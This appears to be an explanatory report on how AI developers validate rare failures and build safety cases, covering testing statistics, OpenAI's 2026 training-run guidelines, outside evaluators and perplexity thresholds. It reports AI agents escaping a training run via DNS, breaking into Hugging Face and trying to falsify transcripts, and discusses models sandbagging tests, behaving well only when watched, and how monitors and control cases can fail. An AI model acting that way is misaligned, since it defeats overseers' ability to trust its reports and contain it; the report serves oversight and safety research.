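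The developer can partly address this by counting each group of agents as one run. To show that a group of 1,200 agents fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the developer would need 3,000 clean, separate group runs, or 3.6 million agents. Varying the tasks and software between groups would make the runs more independent, but the developer can't vary the model because that is what the runs are meant to test.

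### What software engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Flight-control computers are commonly required to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per flight. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that, for ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy of such a system would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

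Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement would save time, as engineers had hoped. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

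Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it does less good. In one system they studied, testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining an agent after a failure.

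They also give a simple result for software about which the tester knows nothing in advance. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because agents are cheap to copy. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than 10 copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft system, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At that scale, developers could test for a failure rate of one in a million, provided the runs are independent. Testing for one in a billion would still take 30,000 copies of the research agent more than 800 years. Someone also has to check whether each run was clean. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that even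 a failure rate of one in a billion could matter, since more than a billion people may eventually run agents continuously.

### What other industries add to testing

Engineers who build very reliable things rely on much more than test records. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers over-engineer parts to withstand more stress than they will meet, keep designs simple, and change little from one generation to the next. Over-engineering works poorly for software, which usually fails because of an unusual combination of events rather than an excess of some measurable stress. Large AI models also aren't simple, and each new one may differ greatly from the last.

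Mathematical proof can also reduce the need for testing. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. It might work for a small program that decides whether an agent's message can leave the cluster, but it doesn't work for the agent itself, because nobody can write down exactly what a good email is.

Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is called on. A plant that needs to be safer than that must have separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could likewise decide that tests will never justify claiming a failure rate below, say, one in 10,000 runs. It could then deny the agent any action for which that rate is too high, unless something else can prevent the harm.

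Medicine relies partly on monitoring drugs after their release, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Complaints about AI agents are no better for estimating how common a failure is.

All this outside knowledge can enter the calculation through Bayesian statistics, in which the tester states a belief before the test and the results then revise it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior belief with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ clean hours, the probability of another t clean hours is

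((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

If a is 1, b works like a number of clean hours assumed before testing. Suppose the developer sets b at 9,000 because of its experience with similar agents. After 1,000 clean hours of testing, the probability of another 1,000 clean hours is 10,000/11,000, or 91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the assumed hours. Most of the confidence comes from the developer's assumption rather than from testing this agent.

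The method at least makes the assumption explicit, so a critic can ask where the 9,000 came from. A good track record is rarely enough to justify a strong prior belief. If a developer knows only that its last four models were safe, the same approach gives the fifth a 5 in 6 chance of being safe, and even that assumes the fifth resembles the other four.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

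A developer can also try to learn more from each run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares tests by how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only about a quarter. But if an attack succeeds against unsafe models 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 10 per cent of the time, a single failed attack divides those odds by nine. This is a good argument for skilled red-teaming, but the developer must know both success rates, because an attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

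*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could predict a serious failure without having seen one. The developer measures the probability that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if it is tiny, then extrapolates from how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about 1 time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 10.

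When the method used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. It also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere, but this was tested only with multiple-choice questions. In the main misuse test, the method underestimated the highest risk about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

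The forecasts have been checked only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and they assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They also depend on the ten most dangerous prompts the tester happened to find. To make such forecasts for the research agent, the developer would need to repeat many situations from a long run, each often enough to measure small probabilities.

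Testers can also make failures more common on purpose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and give each a weight. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

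Their experiments also show that a single clean answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once with its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

The weighting works only if the unsafe version can produce all the failures that the original can. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. They studied single answers. A run of several days would be harder, because small differences between the two versions multiply over thousands of steps. A few heavily weighted failures could then dominate the estimate.

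In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's internals. They split a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 prompts produces somewhat bad behaviour, 1 in 10 of those produces worse behaviour, and the pattern continues for four stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models wrote extremely long answers. But they used artificial prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

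### When a model behaves differently in tests

If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, none of these methods can show how it behaves elsewhere. The rule of three still gives a correct bound, but only on how often the model fails in tests. Forecasts from near misses only predict what would happen in a larger number of tests. Weighting the failures of an unsafe version gives an accurate estimate only of how often the original misbehaves in tests.

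Even with prior evidence that an agent is safe, clean test runs can't rule out that it fails only outside tests. Suppose the developer starts out 90 per cent sure that its agent is safe, with a 5 per cent chance that it is openly unsafe and fails in 1 of every 100 runs anywhere, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails only outside tests. After 1,000 clean test runs, the developer can almost rule out the openly unsafe agent. But the chance that the agent fails only outside tests has risen from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent, because such an agent and a safe one would both have produced the same record. Another million clean runs would leave that chance at about 5.3 per cent.

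Kaur describes this as a limit on information. If a model suspects a test and then decides how to behave, every later result depends on that one decision, so we can't learn more about the model from the results than from the decision itself. The results are again correlated, here because the model's recognition of a test affects them all.

Clean runs still provide some useful evidence if the model doesn't recognise every test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, about 100 of 10,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. To calculate this bound, the developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test.

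Supervised runs on real work avoid the problem if the model doesn't mistake the supervision for a test, but they accumulate slowly. If an engineer checks 50 of the research agent's emails a day before they go out, collecting 3,000 clean ones will take 60 working days. Even if those emails are independent and the engineer misses nothing, the rate of harmful emails could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

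## Combining the evidence in a safety case, and who checks it

By the time the research agent is ready for a mailbox, its developer may have a red-team report, months of monitor alerts, several thousand clean runs and a set of corrigibility tests. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers now also write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

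### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A *claim* is a statement the case must establish, such as "the research agent will not reach the internet during this run". The *evidence* might be that a red team attacked a copy of the cluster for a month and found no way out. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this example that the attackers were at least as skilled as the agent and the copy matched the original. *Assumptions* are what the case takes for granted, for example that nobody will change the network settings before the run ends.

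Safety cases sometimes lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found an outline that goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. If the research agent fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, but it may also have made no real effort or had the wrong tools. The argument has to show why these other explanations are unlikely.

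Assumptions need as much attention as evidence. In its safety case for the training run of 20 September, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, but it could, through a DNS server. A useful case names the person who checks each assumption, how often they do so, and what happens to the run if the assumption is false.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The shape of the tree affects how much confidence the case deserves, and a long case that needs every claim to be true can be weaker than a short one in which any of several claims would be enough. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Now suppose that any one of three claims would be enough to prevent the harm,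 and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false. The chance that all three are false is 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000.

The main claim also has to specify which harms it covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attack on Hugging Face was far below that threshold. A developer could therefore make a sound case that a run won't cause severe harm, even though the AI could still break into another company's systems during the run.

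thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a stricter standard from Sean Heelan, who thinks AI companies should do RL only if they can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi himself would accept some expected damage if it were well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer did pay. Heelan's standard seems the better aim for the entry decision, because outsiders never agreed to take part in a training run. But no developer can offer a literal guarantee, so even a strict safety case has to state how much risk remains.

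### Cannot, is prevented, or will not try

In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe. The clearest argument for a model's safety is that it can't cause one. Once developers can't make that argument, they have to argue that their safeguards would prevent a catastrophe or that the model wouldn't try to cause one.

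Each argument needs its own evidence. Tests of ability support "cannot", red-teaming and tests of monitors support "is prevented", and the tests of limits and honesty support "will not try". But a deceptive model could undermine all three arguments. It could fail an ability test on purpose, behave well whenever it detected a possible test, or give false results if its developers used it to grade tests or monitor other models. The arguments could then fail together, which would make the figure of one in 1,000 far too optimistic.

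In one of Anthropic's three sketches, the developers try to solve this by monitoring the model's activations. They break the activations into *features*, patterns that often correspond to concepts a person would recognise, and pick out the ones connected with deception or harmful plans. If a feature of high concern becomes active, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

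The sketch also includes checks on the tests and the features. Researchers alter truth-related features to make the model treat "this is a test" as true, then "nobody is monitoring this conversation", and compare its behaviour. They also deliberately build three misaligned models. The features should activate whenever one of these models misbehaves, and suppressing them should stop the misbehaviour. The developers never use the features in training, so training doesn't teach the model to hide them.

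All these results are imaginary, and Anthropic thought none of its sketches fully dealt with sabotage. A model deliberately made misaligned may also look quite different inside from one that became misaligned by accident. Later work used some of the same ideas. Anthropic ran a version of the belief experiment by editing what Mythos 5 saw about whether its target was real, and OpenAI keeps graders away from the chain of thought for the same reason that features are kept out of training in the sketch.

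A safety case can no longer argue that the strongest models are unable to hack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. A safety case for Astra therefore has to rely on its safeguards and its disposition. Researchers at AISI have sketched a case that argues safeguards will prevent harm, which they call a control safety case. OpenAI has since published the most detailed public rules for writing safety cases about training.

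### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS escape. They ask for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, AI agents and people review the training tasks and repair those that reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that block further progress. This is sensible because the rest of the alignment evidence is hard to interpret if a model recognises most tests.

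For containment, OpenAI recommends attacking the training environment with checkpoints, or saved versions, of the models in training. This narrows the gap between the attackers that tested a barrier and the stronger model it must hold. The attacks themselves need a safety analysis first. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards, which would have helped with the July agents that tried to falsify theirs.

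Developers should aim for monitoring with high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour, and set a deadline for answering each priority alert. If nobody answers in time, the run pauses automatically. In September, somebody acknowledged the alert within minutes but the run continued for hours, so arguably only a decision should prevent the pause, not an acknowledgement.

The rules about who reviews the case are more unusual. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the safety case must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond. A research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

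Separate vetoes catch more mistakes than a majority vote. If a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 per cent, while the chance that a majority notices is only 50 per cent. But the three reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so they will probably miss many of the same flaws. The dissent helps with this by giving them something else to read.

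If someone discovers a fact that could undermine an approved safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all affected training. Internal oversight bodies can read the cases, and auditors must get enough access to check them. The leader in charge of a run is directly accountable for its safety case, and safety reportedly counts in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish what it learned once the investigation ends.

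These guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, so they can't support an access decision. Strictly, they wouldn't have covered the July attack either, because it came from an evaluation. OpenAI closed the evaluation gap in November with a requirement that applies to every research job that uses an agent. In September, OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice and called a full safety case an "aspirational north star".

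thezvi considers the full list miles ahead of current practice but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a list can't cover a risk nobody has thought of. He would also like board members and technical staff to have vetoes, and would count an attempt as a misalignment incident even when a barrier stops it. The last suggestion would be cheap and valuable. A blocked attempt is bad news about the model, and a developer that records only successful escapes throws that evidence away.

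### The training run that OpenAI held back

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. It said it would first use smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Earlier that month, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

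OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

The same post presents evidence about Astra's alignment, including the tests with planted bait and refused commands. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where users tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI used this evidence to prepare for releasing Astra, whereas the held run was for future versions, and further RL could change the behaviour these tests measured. The post gives no separate results from the smaller-scale work OpenAI had promised to do first, and no test of the repaired environment.

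OpenAI made a good decision when it held the run, and it gave something up to do so. But outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether the restart was justified. Twenty-three days after the restart, a model in training reached the internet through DNS. Whether or not this happened in the same run, a requirement OpenAI had put in place was not yet working.

### What three developers require

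| Developer | Before or during training | Before wider access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An approved safety case for each research job that uses an agent | A safety review before internal use and another before release | Three kinds of senior leader, each with a veto over training; a safety group and a board committee may oversee decisions at each stage |
| Anthropic | An earlier promise to pause training, which it rolled back in February 2026 | Risk reports under its 2026 policy; an affirmative case about misaligned goals under its 2025 policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases (2025) |
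| Google DeepMind | A response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold (2025) | Safety cases as part of its framework | Internal safety and compliance councils (2025) |

The 2025 entries come from *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares the three companies' policies at the time. In its affirmative case, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind tied its response plan to alert thresholds, so the plan depended on tests detecting that a model had become dangerous. A model that deliberately did badly on those tests might never trigger the plan.

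OpenAI's rules are now the most specific about the entry decision. They are also the newest, and OpenAI wrote them after its own agents had broken into another company. Its rules for access are vaguer. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, but it hasn't published a number for what counts as sufficient.

By contrast, Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, Axios reports. The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risks, which now makes a pause depend partly on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is. A risk report can still contain everything a safety case does, but if a company only has to produce the report, it can choose to continue training even when the findings are bad. Making approval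 a condition of training would stop the run by default.

### A short safety case for the research agent

Suppose the research agent's developer has evidence as good as the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published about their own tests. It wants to run the agent in the cluster, then let it write to suppliers. The main claims would look like this:

| Decision | Claim | Evidence and main gap | Mark |
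|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The agent can't get out, even if it tries | Red teams found flaws in almost every connecting service | Unsupported |
| Entry | It can't get out unnoticed | Red teams found no easy hidden route, and monitors caught a real escape; nobody has published their recall | Partly supported |
| Entry | The run stops before serious harm | The stop command is fast, but some harms happen before an alert | Partly supported |
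| Entry | Nothing harmful leaves in reports or code | Almost no tests | Unsupported |
| Access | No email leaves without an engineer's approval | A small mail filter is simple enough to inspect thoroughly | Supported |
| Access | The agent rarely writes an email it shouldn't | Astra sent unauthorised messages in 1.4% of deliberately difficult cases | Partly supported |
| Access | It behaves on real work as it did in tests | OpenAI saw test improvements carry over to real use, but gave no figures; models often suspect tests | Partly supported |
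| Access | Strangers can't take control of it by email | Tests contain only the tricks that their authors thought of | Partly supported |
| Access | It stops when told, even late in a long run | Shutdown tests used short tasks with little to lose | Unsupported |

The entry case has to argue that an escape would set off an alarm and that somebody would stop the agent in time, because it can't argue that escape is impossible. The developer can strengthen this argument by removing from the cluster any passwords, customer data and private code that the agent doesn't need, since an agent could leak these in seconds. Most of the remaining harms take longer, which gives the monitors time to work.

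The developer can also treat everything the agent produces as untrusted, and keep the code it writes out of the main repository until someone has reviewed it with tools the agent can't alter. This limits how far a hidden flaw could spread, but the claim about reports and code remains unsupported because nobody knows how often reviewers miss such flaws. Letting the agent into the cluster seems defensible only with these changes, because the case would otherwise depend too much on a barrier that has repeatedly failed.

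The only supported claim about access concerns a mail filter, which is by far the simplest part of the system. This claim also depends on the rest of the cluster, because an agent that can hack might attack the filter or find another way to send a message. A team member writing the dissent should also point out that an engineer who has approved 3,000 harmless drafts may barely look at the next one. The developer could test this by slipping in harmful drafts and counting how many the engineer approves.

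Suppose the engineer reads 3,000 drafts carefully and finds nothing wrong, which by the rule of three still allows up to one harmful draft in every 1,000. The developer then wants to replace the engineer with an automatic check that blocked 90 per cent of the harmful emails in a test. At 50 emails a day, the agent writes about 12,500 in a working year, so the developer should expect up to

12,500 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1.25

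harmful emails to get through each year. But the emails in the test may be easier to recognise than the agent's real mistakes. If the check blocks only half of the real ones, the figure rises to 6.25.

A developer might accept one or two embarrassing emails a year but not one that gives a supplier's bank details to a thief. The automatic check should therefore handle only emails whose worst outcome is tolerable, and an engineer should keep approving messages about payments, contracts and passwords.

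On this evidence, the developer can justify letting the agent draft emails to suppliers, but not letting it write to them freely. The developer could get two pieces of the missing evidence fairly easily, by ordering the agent to stop on the third day of a task and by hiring people to try to trick it by email, changing their methods as they learned how it responded.

### What safety engineers object to

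Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Engineers identify hazards, decide how to reduce them, and record why each decision was reasonable. AI safety cases often start near the end of development, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and although tests matter, they would not be enough on their own to show that it is safe.

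For AI, this would mean considering hazards before training. A developer might leave certain material about weapons out of the training text, or decide against a more capable design because it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The developer would then give its reasons in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who don't adopt methods like these can't cite other industries' success as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

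They also warn of *paper safety*, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has a related worry that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a good answer in principle, but someone who needs approval to start a run has a strong reason to look for evidence in favour of it. Much therefore depends on whether the person writing the dissent is free to embarrass the person seeking approval.

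OpenAI's later guidelines address part of this criticism, although they don't mention it. They require a safety case before training continues, and they include the training data and graders. But OpenAI also requires a case for each research job, and Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case across stages that affect each other. The July incident supports their objection, because a case covering only the July tests would have left out the earlier leaks during the main model's training.

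Their comparison with aircraft is limited because no theory of generalisation predicts how decisions made during development will affect a model. Careful decisions make a model more likely to be safe, but the safety case still has to rely heavily on tests.

Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases to cover the organisation, and they reject the suggestion that a developer's safety culture matters only for weaker systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports a similar concern from David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years. He argues that the company fixes problems only after they appear, and that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineers or airlines. The September escape partly fits his description, because OpenAI built Control Room after an automatic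 stop had failed. The August hold fits less well, because OpenAI delayed that run before anything had gone wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

A colleague's dissent is useful, but the colleague still works for the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of these agreements.

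Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo confirmed that training doesn't reward subversion, that tests don't provoke it, and that monitors would notice it, OpenAI would have independent support for large parts of a safety case.

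METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. An outsider needs evidence of missed failures to estimate the monitors' recall, which is the share of failures they catch. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreed scope is narrower. A second, broader assessment of the monitors still depends on further agreement.

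Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the entry decision most needs checking for those models. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

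The terms also limit what the public will learn. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and a reader who sees several refusals will at least know which areas to be suspicious about.

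thezvi is glad that OpenAI is doing this but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For a safety case, this is the biggest omission. An evaluator who tests a model can show that a claim about the model is false, but somebody also has to check that OpenAI really paused the runs it promised to pause, and that its reviewers read the dissents.

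Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October, also see the arrangement as a retreat from the pledge and say it makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and the dismissals may make employees more cautious even if OpenAI had good reasons.

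### Shared standards and the law

Outside evaluators need a standard, and at present each developer writes its own. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI has also called for international standards, which could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and common minimums for technical safeguards, according to a company post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

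Common definitions would help with basic problems such as the missing recall figures. If every developer had to report recall and false alarms on the same hidden set of incidents, outsiders could compare their monitors. But a body set up by developers might choose minimum standards they already meet. It would be more credible if people with no stake in any developer chose the tests.

Laws already require some disclosure, mostly closer to the access decision than to the entry decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that the company has released, but it covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It might cover a model that escapes from a training run,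 but it would not cover a routine decision to start the run.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised the White House that they would police themselves. OpenAI says its embedded evaluators are part of how it is keeping that promise. Florida's attorney general wants much stricter oversight and has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. If the court agreed, development would depend on an outside check for the first time in the cases this report covers, but judges would need to decide beforehand who was qualified to approve the guardrails and what evidence they should accept.

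### Tying more capable models to proven safeguards

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each agreed threshold. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that common rules would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. It cites its own pause, which it began without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

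Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. If they are right, good results on alignment tests would never be enough for a safety case, which would also have to show that people can still follow what the system is doing.

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

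exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

The measure is useful for a safety rule because a developer can calculate it early in training, before the model can act as an agent, and the result doesn't depend on someone inventing a hard enough test. But Pachocki acknowledges that values are difficult to compare between laboratories. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −300, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a perplexity of about 10 and the second about 4.5, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring per letter would remove this difference, but the laboratories would still have to use the same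 text and be sure that none of them had trained on it.

Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness when measuring agents, because RL can make a model far more persistent and better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay under the threshold while its agents became more dangerous. The other evaluations would have to detect this, and a model might recognise them as tests.

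For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests that developers should mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, because monitoring becomes harder as models improve. A strict version of this rule would be better than a promise to be careful, because it would constrain OpenAI itself. Chain-of-thought monitoring worked substantially less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company might have had to find another way to monitor Astra before training it further.

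OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity over time to help develop a common measure. The figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. For now, a developer that wanted to cross a threshold would measure its own model, judge its own safeguards and decide whether the proof was good enough.
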